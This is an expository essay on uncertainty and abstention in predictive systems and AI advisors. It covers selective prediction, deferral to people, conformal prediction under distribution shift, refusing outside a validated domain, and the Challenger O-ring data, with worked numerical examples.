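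The guarantee also covers only the average over all the questions the system answers, so, like overall coverage, it can hold even when results on cold components are poor. The probability δ refers to the chance of having drawn an unrepresentative sample. New questions must come from the same source as that sample, so the guarantee no longer applies if the questions shift, unless somebody corrects for the shift. The method also doesn't guarantee that the system will answer any particular share of questions.

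*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies the same idea to answers from language models. The developer decides what counts as a right answer, which could be any number within 10% of the true value. The developer lists K possible cutoffs before looking at the results, tests each with a failure probability of δ/K, and uses the loosest one that passes. If none passes, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

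Dividing δ in this way means the advisor needs more evidence. With 20 cutoffs and a δ of 5%, it needs 117 right answers in a row to support an error rate below 5%, compared with 59 for a single cutoff. The algorithm that Dong and Shinnou print omits both precautions by taking its cutoffs from the sample itself and testing each one at the full δ, so their theorem doesn't cover a developer who copies it.

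### Why real systems fall short

A perfect ranking of the ten repairs would put the seven good estimates first. The error rate would stay at zero up to an answer rate of 70%, then rise to 12.5%, 22% and 30%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study the gap between this ideal curve and the curves of real systems. They trace it to five sources:

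- The inputs don't fully determine the outcome.
- The model is too simple to capture the pattern.
- The confidence score ranks some wrong answers above right ones.
- The sample is small, so the measured error rates are partly luck.
- Training was imperfect, or the new cases differ from the old ones.

The first source puts the ideal out of reach for some questions, such as revenue in ten years.

Rabanser and Papernot's most useful finding for developers is that recalibration, which adjusts stated confidence to match past accuracy, does little to improve an advisor's choice of which questions to decline. If an advisor is right 70% of the time when it says 90%, and 50% of the time when it says 80%, its developers can relabel these answers as 70% and 50%. But the answers stay in the same order of confidence, so at any given answer rate the advisor declines the same questions and makes the same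 mistakes. On CIFAR-100, the most widely used kind of recalibration made stated confidence more accurate but barely narrowed the gap between the model's performance and that of a perfect ranking. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks narrowed it the most, because averaging changes the order.

Recalibration still matters to anyone who uses Chow's rule. With a threshold of 80%, the advisor would have answered both groups of questions before the relabeling and neither group after it. Calibration lets the advisor decline at the intended level of expected error, but its ranking of the questions limits how much it can gain by declining.

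Developers may be able to rank a language model's answers by expected error more accurately if they monitor the model as it works. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate the chance that a model's final answer to a math problem would be right, based on the model's internal state partway through. The system stops and declines to answer as soon as this estimate falls below the value placed on declining, which amounts to applying Chow's rule at every step.

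The method was tested on Phi-3, a small language model that solved only 16% of a set of olympiad problems. When the system declined 90% of the problems, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for simpler methods. That is a large improvement, though a perfect ranking would have scored 100%. Math problems also suit the method because a computer can check the answers and so supply plenty of training examples, whereas an advisor forecasting revenue ten years ahead would have to wait ten years to check each forecast.

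### Handing the question to a person

Chow's rule with a fixed d assumes the same penalty every time the advisor declines. *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023), for example, sends declined cases to people and assigns each one the same penalty. But people are better at some questions than others, and learning to defer, a form of selective prediction, accounts for this.

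Let p be the chance that the advisor is right on a question, q the chance that the available person is right on the same question, and k the cost of the person's time. Answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, and deferring has an expected cost of k + (1 − q). The advisor should therefore defer when

q − p > k

The table compares this rule with a fixed threshold of 80% on three invented engineering questions, with k = 0.05.

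| Question | Advisor right | Person right | Fixed threshold | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard beam | 85% | 99% | Answer | Defer |
| Unusual joint | 75% | 95% | Decline | Defer |
| Component at an untested temperature | 60% | 55% | Decline | Answer |

The two rules disagree about the beam because the person is almost never wrong about beams, and about the untested component because the person knows even less about it than the advisor does.

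The last row shows a problem with using the deferral rule by itself. The advisor gives an answer with a 40% chance of being wrong because the person would do worse. If a laboratory test would settle the question with a loss of only 0.2, the test is better than relying on either the advisor or the person. The rule works well only if it includes every real option, such as running a test or postponing the launch.

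It also needs an estimate of q for each kind of question. A hospital could estimate q from its staff's decisions on past cases, although clinicians may judge a case differently once they know the system has withheld a prediction. A public chatbot usually has no information about who is asking or whom they could turn to.

### Who sets the cost of declining?

Selective prediction requires somebody to set a penalty for declining to answer, and critics can fairly ask how. Geifman and El-Yaniv, who support the approach, give the example of a self-driving system that can hand control back to the driver. It's hard to say how large the penalty for a handover should be compared with the penalty for a driving error. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, add that the two penalties may not be in the same units.

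According to Franc and colleagues, developers don't have to set a penalty for declining. They could instead cap the error rate among the answers and have the system answer as many questions as possible, or set a minimum answer rate and have it make as few errors as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy has the same form whether developers set a penalty, an error cap or a minimum answer rate. The system answers when the expected error is below some cutoff and declines when it is above. For cases exactly at the cutoff, it may need to choose at random. A hospital that can't set a penalty for declining may still know that its staff can review 30 cases a day. Denis and colleagues prefer to fix the share of declined cases because a penalty is hard to interpret and doesn't directly control how often the system declines.

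These alternatives are easier to state, but they can leave some users with unreliable answers. Suppose an advisor receives 100 questions and must keep its error rate at or below 5%. It has a 1% chance of being wrong on each of 90 questions and a 41% chance on each of the other ten. If it answers all 100, it can expect 0.9 + 4.1 = 5 errors, which is exactly the limit. An advisor that tries to answer as many questions as possible should therefore answer them all, and ten people will get answers with a 41% chance of being wrong. Chow's rule with d = 0.05 would decline those ten. A minimum answer rate can be worse, because an advisor that has to answer 70% of questions must do so even in a month when most of them concern untested temperatures.

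A better reply is to let the penalty for declining vary by case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule this way, so the threshold varies too. The homeowner's advisor would then need to be 80% sure about an ordinary pump and 99% sure about one that could flood the basement. If the advisor can't tell what is at stake, it can ask, because a renovation estimate might be accurate enough for deciding whether to seek quotes but much too rough for signing a contract.

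Defenders can also point out that every developer assumes something about how bad declining is compared with a wrong answer. Developers who make a chatbot answer everything are acting as if declining were always worse than giving even its worst answer. Developers who reward a model in training for right answers and never for declining build in a similar assumption. It's better to choose a figure for this openly, even a rough one.

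Varying the threshold can also help when the confidence score ranks errors badly. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's rule is guaranteed to be the best only if the probabilities are exact. If a system is overconfident about one category and underconfident about another, a single threshold lets through too many answers in the first category and too few in the second. They proposed a separate threshold for each category and tested this on images of English farmland, classifying each pixel as one of five types, such as potatoes or bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at every rate of declining up to 20%.

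That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same pixels they used to measure accuracy. The idea still applies to an advisor that handles many subjects. If its record showed that it was overconfident about drug doses, its developers could require a stated confidence of 95% for doses and 80% for paint quantities. They could also check whether it declines questions from some groups of users unusually often.

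However, each extra threshold needs its own evidence. If an advisor handles ten kinds of question, its developers need at least 590 checked answers, 59 of each kind, to support an error rate below 5% for each kind. They have no checked answers for components at temperatures that nobody has tested.

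## The case for ranges set by past errors

An advisor can also use its checked answers to set the width of its ranges. If nearly all of its past cost estimates came within $3,400 of the bill, it can give the next one as a range of plus or minus $3,400. Conformal prediction, pioneered by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in the 1990s, turns this practice into a method with a guarantee. The method assumes only that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. It doesn't require the errors to follow a particular distribution, and it doesn't rely on the advisor's own account of how uncertain it is.

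### From 19 errors to a range

The simplest version is split conformal prediction, which Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe in roughly these steps:

1. Divide the past cases into two groups.
2. Build the model from the first group only.
3. Use the model to estimate each case in the second group, and record the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
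4. Sort these n errors from smallest to largest. For coverage of 1 − α, take the error in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number.
5. Add this error to the new estimate and subtract it from the new estimate. The results are the ends of the range.

The second group has to be separate because the model has already learned from the answers in the first, so its errors there would be misleadingly small.

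Suppose the second group contains 19 renovations, and the advisor's errors on them, in dollars, were 100, 200, 300, 400, 500, 600, 700, 900, 1,000, 1,200, 1,300, 1,500, 1,600, 1,800, 2,000, 2,300, 2,700, 3,400 and 6,000. For a 90% range, the advisor uses the 18th smallest error (0.9 × 20 = 18), which is $3,400. If it estimates that the next job will cost $20,000, its range is $16,600 to $23,400.

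To see why this works, imagine that the new job is finished and its error joins the other 19. Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being one of the 18 smallest. If it is, at most 17 past errors are smaller, so it can't exceed the 18th smallest past error and the bill lies inside the range. If it ranks 19th or 20th, at least 18 past errors are smaller and the bill lies outside. Coverage is therefore exactly 90%. (Ties can only raise it, and so can rounding up in step 4, by less than 1 in n + 1.)

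Ranges set by past errors have the same coverage for a poor model as for a good one, but they are wider for the poor model because its errors are larger. The estimates can come from a regression or a language model, and the same steps can correct intervals that a language model has stated.

The method also works for the contractor who needed to reserve the 75th percentile of the cost. The advisor can subtract each estimate from its bill, keep the signs this time, and sort the 19 differences. The position is 0.75 × 20 = 15, so the contractor should reserve the new estimate plus the 15th smallest difference. Unlike the contractor's earlier advisor, this one doesn't have to assume that all costs within some range are equally likely.

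### Too few past cases

With only eight past errors, the position for a 90% range is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth error. Barber and colleagues define the margin as infinite in this case. This follows from the rank argument, because the new error has only an 8 in 9 chance, or 89%, of being no larger than the largest past error, so using that error as the margin can't guarantee 90%.

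An infinite range is in effect a refusal. Unlike a refusal under Chow's rule, it depends only on the number of past cases and the promised coverage. A finite range requires at least 1/α − 1 past errors:

| Promised coverage | Past errors needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

The same record can therefore be long enough to answer one user but not another. With 19 past renovations, the advisor can give a homeowner a 90% range but can't give a lender a 99% range. It could tell the lender this and offer the 90% range instead.

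Used as a rule for declining, this method lets the advisor give any finite range, even one from $2,000 to $200,000 that nobody could use, so its developers still need something like the tolerances of selective prediction to catch ranges that are too wide. A more serious problem is that somebody has to decide which past cases count. If Thiokol's engineers had counted only launches at about 26°F, they would have had none, and the range would have been infinite at any level of coverage. But an advisor with 500 past errors on warm seals could apply the same five steps and give a narrow range for a cold seal.

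### An average, not a promise about one case

The 90% is an average over all the sets of 19 past jobs that the advisor might have had, so the coverage from any one set can be higher or lower. For example, the range will contain fewer than 80% of future bills if at least 18 of the 19 past errors come from the smallest 80% of all errors. The chance of that is 0.8¹⁹ + 19 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁸, or about 8%. More data reduces this variation, and with 999 past errors the true coverage will usually be within two percentage points of 90%.

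The second kind of averaging is over the new cases, and more data doesn't remove it. Because of it, the intervals for cold components could have 60% coverage when overall coverage was 90%. In an example from Barber and colleagues, a doctor's ranges for a drug's effect on blood pressure could be right for 95% of all patients and wrong for every patient under 25.

What each patient wants is coverage for people with exactly their features x:

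P(true value is in the range | features = x) ≥ 1 − α, for almost every x

Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee case-by-case coverage without further assumptions. If a method achieves it for every possible distribution of the data, its ranges must have infinite expected width at almost every set of feature values, except those that have a positive probability of recurring exactly. This is because when features vary continuously, the records contain nobody who matches a given patient exactly. Unless researchers assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, the outcomes at those exact values could be unlike everything nearby. With such an assumption and enough data, they can get close to case-by-case coverage, but the guarantee then depends on the assumption.

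Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be possible, such as 95% coverage in every subgroup that contains at least 10% of patients. A simple way to meet it is to give every patient a 99.5% range. At most 0.5% of patients then get a wrong range, and even if all of them belong to one subgroup of 10%, they make up only 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that when features vary continuously, no method that works for every distribution can do essentially better.

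If the errors are normally distributed, a 99.5% range is about 43% wider than a 95% range, which many users could accept, but it is much wider if a few jobs go disastrously wrong. Split conformal prediction would also need at least 199 past errors instead of 19. Asking about the average patient with these features, instead of about this patient, doesn't avoid the difficulty. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for averages and medians.

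These results concern every possible subgroup, including ones nobody would think to ask about. If developers choose a few groups in advance, they can apply the five steps to each group separately and promise 90% coverage in each. Each group then needs at least nine past errors. Where groups overlap, Barber and colleagues use the largest margin from any group the new case belongs to, with a small correction. An advisor with a separate group for components below freezing would find no past errors in it and return an infinite range, which is the right response to the engineer, but its developers have to realize beforehand that temperature matters.

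### Weighting the past

Sometimes the new cases differ from the past ones in a known way. Suppose an advisor is asked about cold components more often than before, but components with the same features are as strong as they ever were. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the mix of features changes while the relation between features and outcomes stays the same. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* how to restore the guarantee by giving past cases different weights.

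Let p(x) be how common features x are among past cases, and q(x) how common they are among new ones. The weight is w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Now imagine all n + 1 cases shuffled together, with the outcomes known, and ask which is the new one. If it is case i, the probability of seeing these features is q(xᵢ) multiplied by the p of every other case. That equals w(xᵢ) multiplied by the p of all n + 1 cases. The second factor is the same whichever case is new, and so are the probabilities of the outcomes given the features, so both cancel:

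chance that case i is the new one = w(xᵢ) / (sum of all n + 1 weights)

With equal weights, this is 1/(n + 1) and the ordinary rank argument applies. If the weights differ, the advisor sorts the errors as before, treating the new case's unknown error as infinite so that its weight comes last. It then adds up the weights, starting from the smallest error, until the sum reaches 90% of the total. The new error has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the error at that point.

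Suppose that an advisor has 99 past cases, each with a weight of 1. The margin depends on the weight of the new case:

| Weight of new case | Total weight | 90% of total | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 90th smallest error |
| 5 | 104 | 93.6 | 94th smallest error |
| 11 | 110 | 99 | Largest error |
| 20 | 119 | 107.1 | Infinite |

A weight of 20 means that cases of this kind are now 20 times as common, relative to the others, as they were in the past data. The 99 past cases make up less than 90% of the total weight, so the advisor has to decline. An advisor that ignored the shift would use the 90th smallest error as the margin for this case and give no warning.

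Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 NASA measurements of airfoil noise. They created a shift by drawing some kinds of test case more often than others, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times, aiming for 90% coverage. Ordinary split conformal ranges contained the true value 90.2% of the time without the shift and 82.2% with it. Using the true weights raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

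The researchers knew the true weights because they had made the shift themselves, but an advisor has to estimate them, for example by training a classifier to tell new cases from past ones. If the classifier gives a case a probability c of being new, the weight is c/(1 − c), up to a constant that cancels. This method requires the features of many new cases but not their outcomes. In the airfoil experiment, it gave 91.0% coverage with either of two kinds of classifier.

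It would be harder for most advisors, for several reasons:

- The airfoil data had five features, and one of the two classifiers happened to have exactly the right form for the shift. A question to a chatbot can differ from past questions in thousands of ways. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that correct coverage requires a ratio in many dimensions to be known exactly or approximated well.
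- The first few questions of a new kind are too few to show how common that kind will become.
- If the past data has no cases of some kind, the weight has no finite value. The second airfoil classifier was sometimes certain that a case was new, in about 2% of the cases it met, and this implied an infinite weight. The researchers capped its probabilities at 99% to avoid numerical trouble. For a launch at 26°F, a cap of this kind could hide the very thing the advisor needs to report.
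- Unequal weights also waste data. If 90 past cases have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 10, a common formula values the 100 cases at about 33 equally weighted ones, so coverage varies more from one sample to another.

The task is much easier when the cause of the shift is known. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that wants ranges for its own patients based on another hospital's records. If the hospitals differ only in their proportions of men and women, the weights depend only on a patient's sex. If women are 50% of patients at the hospital that supplied the records and 80% at the hospital that wants the ranges, each woman in the records gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each man a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

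### A reform in Vietnam

Weighting assumes that the relation between features and outcomes hasn't changed. In *Do Machine Learning Ensembles Beat Published Quotas?*, Mai and Kang (2026) studied a case at Vietnamese universities where it had changed. They combined predictions from several models with the quota each degree program publishes beforehand to forecast how many first-year students the program would enroll. Universities must by law pay a fine if they exceed a quota by more than a small margin.

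Mai and Kang wanted wide ranges for unpredictable programs and narrow ones for predictable programs, so they trained another model to predict each program's typical error size. They divided each past error by its predicted size, found the margin in the usual way, and multiplied it by the predicted error size for the new program. They also gave every university equal total weight, because programs at the same university tend to have similar errors.

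Before its 2025 intake, Vietnam abolished its separate early-admission rounds, and that year's applicants were the first to sit a redesigned national exam. Mai and Kang applied the ranges they had calibrated on 2024 to the new year without changing them:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 90% ranges | 89.3% | 74.6% |
| Width of ranges, in students | 65.6 | 51.2 |
| Average error of forecasts, in students | 11.3 | 18.5 |

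The errors grew by 63% while the ranges became 22% narrower. The error model used several signals, including how far a program's intake had been from its quota the year before. In 2024, 62.8% of programs reported filling their quotas exactly, up from 38.7% in 2023. Some of this may have been an artifact of reporting, since 71 universities reported an intake equal to the quota for every program they listed. These exact matches made the programs look unusually predictable, and the model predicted errors 19% smaller on average for 2025. That year, only 10.4% of programs filled their quotas exactly. One private pharmacy program with a quota of 300 and a forecast of 285 enrolled 28 students.

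Ranges of constant width did better on average, containing the true intake for 83.3% of programs, but in the largest fifth of programs they did so for only 65.8%, compared with 76.4% for the adjusted ranges. Nearly half of the universities had not published their 2025 intake when Mai and Kang collected the data, so the size of the drop may differ nationwide. But when they repeated the test and separated the forecast data more strictly from the range data, coverage in 2025 was even lower, at 71.7%.

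This is the strongest evidence here against relying on past errors alone. The advisor had thousands of past cases, so the formula never came close to an infinite range. Such a range signals a shortage of similar cases, not a change in how similar-looking cases turn out. Weights could have corrected for a change in the mix of programs, but not for a change in how often a program with given features filled its quota. The problem was foreseeable because the government had announced the reform, and an advisor told about it could have withdrawn its 90% promise.

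### Discounting old cases and learning from misses

The statisticians behind weighted conformal prediction have also studied what happens when the relation itself may change. In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, they let the developer fix the weights in advance, for example by giving older cases less weight. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats these fixed weights separately from those for covariate shift, which depend on each case's features. Fixed weights don't restore the full guarantee, but the loss has a limit:

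coverage ≥ 1 − α − sum over past cases of (share of weight × dᵢ)

Each past case has a weight between 0 and 1, the new case has a weight of 1, and a case's share is its weight divided by the total. The distance dᵢ, which runs from 0 to 1, is the largest change in the probability of any event in the whole data set if past case i and the new case were swapped. If no swap changed any probability, the cases would be exchangeable and the chance of a miss would be unaffected. Otherwise, swapping case i can change the chance of a miss by at most dᵢ, and that change is weighted by the case's share.

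Suppose an advisor has 99 past renovations, 50 from before a change in the building code and 49 from after it. Let d be 0.2 for the older ones and zero for the newer ones. With equal weights, the older cases hold 50% of the total weight, so the loss in coverage is at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percentage points, and a 90% range has at least 80% coverage. If the advisor reduces the weight of each older case to 0.1, the older cases' share falls to 5/55, or about 9%, and coverage is at least 88%.

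This bound holds for any kind of change, but nobody can calculate it without knowing the distances. It is more useful for explaining why an advisor should favor recent cases than for telling a user what coverage to expect. It would not have helped with the 2025 forecasts, because every past case came from before the reform.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, needs no weights or distances. The advisor starts with the miss rate it wants, α, and changes the rate it uses after each outcome:

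next rate = current rate + γ × (α − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last range missed the true value and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a small step size that the developer chooses. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the rate from 0.10 to 0.055, so the next range is set at 94.5%. A hit raises the rate from 0.10 to 0.105, which makes the next range slightly narrower.

Three misses in a row would lower the miss rate from 0.10 to −0.035. When the rate is zero or less, the advisor gives an infinite range, so it would in effect decline the next eight questions while the rate rose by 0.005 after each one. Infinite ranges never miss, so the rate cannot fall far below zero. Similarly, when the rate is above 1, the advisor gives an empty range, which always misses and brings the rate back down.

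Over T questions, the rate changes in total by γ × (Tα − number of misses). Because the rate can't move far outside the interval from 0 to 1, this total can't exceed about 1 in either direction, so the share of misses must be within about 1/(γT) of α. With α = 10% and γ = 0.05, the share will be between roughly 8% and 12% after 1,000 questions, however the world changes in the meantime. After ten questions, the bound is too wide to rule out any share of misses.

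The guarantee needs no assumption about the data, but it applies only to coverage over the long run. An advisor could reach 90% coverage by giving nine of every ten users an infinite range and the tenth an empty one, which would help none of them. The rule also requires the true value soon after each range is given, and many outcomes aren't known until much later. In Vietnam, all the programs admit their students at about the same time, once a year. Mai and Kang recommend yearly updates, which could widen the ranges for 2026 but would have come too late for those for 2025.

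### When to issue no guarantee

Discounting and updating both rely on outcomes from after the change, so until some arrive, an advisor may have no basis for any guarantee. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, state that their procedure can't guarantee anything for shifts it hasn't seen, and instead report how often it fails. They studied small language models that choose from a list of options, such as the topic of a customer's message. The target was for the models to be wrong on at most 10% of the questions they answered.

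One system used conformal prediction to produce a set of options meant to contain the right one, and answered only when the set had a single member. It exceeded the target error rate in 9 to 14 of 27 tests under distribution shift. A second system used a learned score for the risk of error, with a cutoff that the researchers certified on checked answers, and exceeded the target in only 3 to 5 tests. The comparison is a little unfair to conformal prediction, because its guarantee is that the sets will contain the right option and doesn't cover the error rate among single-member sets. With a simpler confidence score, the certified cutoff exceeded the target in 5 to 15 tests, so much of the improvement came from the better score.

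A developer can lower a system's error rate by having it answer fewer questions, but a system that declines almost everything is useless. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers an operator who sets two conditions for new questions: the system must answer at least a minimum share of them, and at most a maximum share of its answers may be wrong. The procedure uses past questions with checked answers and a sample of new questions without answers. It either certifies a cutoff that meets both conditions, with a stated confidence such as 95%, or refuses to certify any.

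Liu and colleagues show that the amount of data needed depends on the slack, the gap between the answer rate the operator demands and the highest rate at which the system could stay within the error limit. If the system could answer at most 70% of questions within the limit, an operator who demands 65% has half as much slack as one who demands 60%, and needs roughly four times as much data of both kinds. In simulations, the number of checked answers needed grew almost exactly with the inverse square of the slack, as predicted.

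The central result covers the case where the weights are unknown and the operator knows only that no kind of question has become more than, for example, twice as common as before. Liu and colleagues prove that for any procedure with a valid guarantee, and any amount of data, there is a system that comfortably meets both conditions but that the procedure will refuse to certify at least half the time. An operator who wants a valid guarantee therefore has to accept some unnecessary refusals or assume more about the shift.

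One such assumption is that the questions fall into groups, fixed in advance, and that the shift changes only how common each group is. The procedure can then estimate one weight per group, but it needs a lot of data. In one simulated setting, a version that knew the true weights always issued a certificate once it had 16,384 samples, while the version that estimated them needed 1,048,576. Across 1,024 settings, the version that knew the weights issued certificates in 583 and the version that estimated them in 8, and none of the certificates was wrong. A weighted conformal rule, which isn't designed to guarantee both conditions, issued certificates in 40 settings and broke the conditions significantly more often than allowed in all 40.

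The guarantee holds only if the assumption about groups is true. Liu and colleagues built an artificial case in which the shift also raised the share of questions within each group that the system got wrong. The procedure issued false certificates, and nothing in its output showed that they were false.

They also tried the procedure on real questions, with questions about Wikipedia articles as the past data and questions about news stories as the new data. The operator required an answer rate of at least 60% and an error rate of at most 10%. The procedure did not certify either of two language models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in any of the 1,000 trials for each. Using the correct answers, the researchers then estimated that Llama could have answered only about 5% of the questions within the error limit, and DeepSeek about 21%. A simpler method that treated its estimates as accurate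 approved Llama in 99.9% of trials, and about 28% of the answers it let through were wrong.

Both refusals were right, but they are weak evidence that the procedure can tell a good system from a bad one. It issued so few certificates in the simulations that it might well have refused a system that met the conditions. An operator who receives a refusal can learn which of the two tests failed. More checked answers may help if it was the error-rate test, and a larger sample of new questions may help if it was the answer-rate test. Neither would have helped with the news questions, for which the operator needed a better model or had to accept a lower answer rate.

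## The case for refusing outside a validated domain

Liu and colleagues' procedure uses test results to decide whether a system may answer at all. Supporters of the fourth position want the same approach for every number an advisor gives. They hold that an advisor should give a number only for the kinds of case on which somebody has already checked its answers. Those kinds of case are its validated domain. Outside that domain, they say, it should refuse, however confident it is.

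Outside the validated domain, an advisor's confidence is an extrapolation, like the prediction itself, which is a reason to discount it. Suppose an engineer fits a curve to damage records for a seal, all from 53°F or above. The curve gives a 50% chance of damage at 40°F, and the log-odds of damage, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by 0.1 for each degree below that. The chance is then 73% at 30°F, 95% at 10°F and 99.3% at −10°F, so an advisor using this curve becomes more confident as the temperature falls further below the tested range. With d = 0.05, Chow's rule would have the advisor decline at 30°F and answer at −10°F.

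### How professionals withhold a figure

Toxicologists use computer models to predict a chemical's effects, such as whether it will cause mutations, from its structure. In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on what a regulator should know about such a model. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) list a clearly defined property, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, measures of accuracy and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. The domain is included because these models simplify chemistry and predict reliably only for some structures, properties and mechanisms.

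A good model can still give a bad prediction, so the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) tells regulators how to judge individual predictions. Regulators should not consider a prediction further if the substance is clearly outside the model's domain or falls under a limitation the developers have listed. For example, if a model covers only certain classes of organic chemicals, regulators should set aside its prediction for a chemical of another class, even if the chemical's physical properties are all within the model's ranges.

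A laboratory test usually takes the prediction's place. The European Chemicals Agency's *How to use and report (Q)SARs* (2025) allows companies to replace standard tests with model predictions only under certain conditions. *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity*, from the British advisory committee on mutagens (COM), similarly says that a substance with no test data should be inside the model's domain. The OECD's rule allows exceptions with a valid justification, such as when no test is technically possible and somebody still needs a number. It therefore partly accommodates the argument that people who must act need a figure.

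Medical laboratories routinely withhold figures that fall outside a test's reportable range, the span of values over which the laboratory can show that the instrument measures accurately. US regulations require a laboratory to verify this range before it reports patients' results. If a laboratory has verified an analyzer from 10 to 500 units and a blood sample reads 730, it reports only "greater than 500". It can also dilute the sample to a fifth of its strength and test it again. If the diluted sample reads 160, the laboratory reports 5 × 160 = 800. Similarly, many home glucose meters show "HI" instead of a figure when the reading is above 600 mg/dL, and a person with diabetes who sees this knows enough to get help.

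Auditors, who give opinions rather than measurements, also have a formal way to decline. Under the international standard ISA 705, they must disclaim an opinion on a company's accounts if they can't get enough evidence and the errors they might have missed could be both material (big enough to affect readers' decisions) and pervasive (not confined to one part of the accounts). They then state in their report that they express no opinion and explain why, for example because a fire destroyed the stock records. If the possible errors are material but confined to one part, they give a qualified opinion, in which they vouch for everything else. The US Department of Defense received a disclaimer for 2018, the year of its first department-wide audit, and for each of the next six years.

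Feeling certain is not enough to justify giving a figure in any of these professions. Auditors who privately think the accounts are right must still disclaim an opinion. But the reader usually gets something in place of the figure, such as a laboratory's bound or an auditor's explanation of what was missing. Dilution goes further by bringing the sample within the tested range, much as the engineers wanted to do with the launch by waiting for 53°F.

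### Drawing the boundary

The OECD doesn't prescribe one way to define a domain. The simplest is to record the lowest and highest value of each input in the test data. This is easy to explain, but it doesn't catch cases where each input is within its range and the combination is unlike anything in the test data.

Suppose engineers have tested a component at temperatures from 20 to 120°F and pressures from 125 to 875 psi. The temperatures average 70°F with a standard deviation of 20, and the pressures average 500 psi with a standard deviation of 150. The test rig heats up as the pressure rises, so temperature and pressure have a correlation of 0.8. Somebody then asks about 30°F and 800 psi. Both values are within the tested ranges, but the engineers have hardly ever tested a cold component at high pressure.

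A measure of distance that takes the correlation into account will catch this. Let a and b be the number of standard deviations by which the two inputs differ from their averages, and r their correlation. The Mahalanobis distance D is given by

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

At 110°F and 800 psi, a and b are both 2, so D² = 1.6/0.36 and the distance is 2.1. At 30°F and 800 psi, a is −2 and b is 2, so D² = 14.4/0.36 and the distance is 6.3. The cold case is three times as far from the center of the tests, although its temperature and pressure are each as far from their averages as in the hot case.

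Distance from the validated domain has to be measured on features relevant to the question. The OECD warns that a general index of similarity between molecules may not be enough, because a fragment that matters for one property may not matter for another. Combinations of fragments can also matter. Cross-linking agents, for example, have two reactive parts and can link other molecules together, which a molecule with only one of those parts can't do.

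Developers also use knowledge of mechanisms to draw the boundary of a model's domain. Some toxicity models search a molecule for fragments that chemists know to be harmful. If such a model finds none, the molecule may be harmless, or it may contain a harmful fragment that nobody has studied. The OECD asks for further explanation if a model predicts that a substance won't cause skin allergies but chemists know that the substance binds to proteins, a common cause of such allergies. A well-tested mechanism can also extend a domain. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because they have checked the laws of motion in many other settings.

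Regulators use other evidence to judge substances near the boundary of the domain. They can check how well the model predicts similar substances with known results, and good performance there can support a prediction even for a substance formally outside the domain. Developers who narrow the domain generally get better measured accuracy, but the model then covers fewer questions.

These methods are harder to apply to a general chatbot. Even a question with only ten relevant inputs, each of which can be low, medium or high, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations, and a test set of ordinary size won't include most of them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that with more than about 100 inputs, a new case almost never falls inside the region that past cases enclose. Image classifiers still get many such cases right. A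 chatbot that refused every new combination would refuse nearly everything, so its developers have to decide which inputs matter. This is feasible for a dose calculator or a strength model that the chatbot calls on, but much less so for its general knowledge.

### The Challenger at 31°F

The Challenger shuttle launch is the best-known case of someone needing a number outside the tested range. Data from 23 earlier flights covered joint temperatures from 53 to 81°F. Forecasts for the launch varied, and statisticians who later studied the decision used 31°F. That is 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, while the full range of earlier flights was only 28 degrees.

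On the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers and managers discussed a plot of the seven flights with heat damage to the O-rings. The points made a U shape with no clear trend. The plot left out the 16 undamaged flights because people thought they gave no information about temperature, according to a 1989 paper by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (introduction reprinted in Cherry's *'Challenger'*). All 16 had launched at 66°F or above. Across all 23 flights, the O-rings were damaged on all four below 65°F and on three of the 19 above it.

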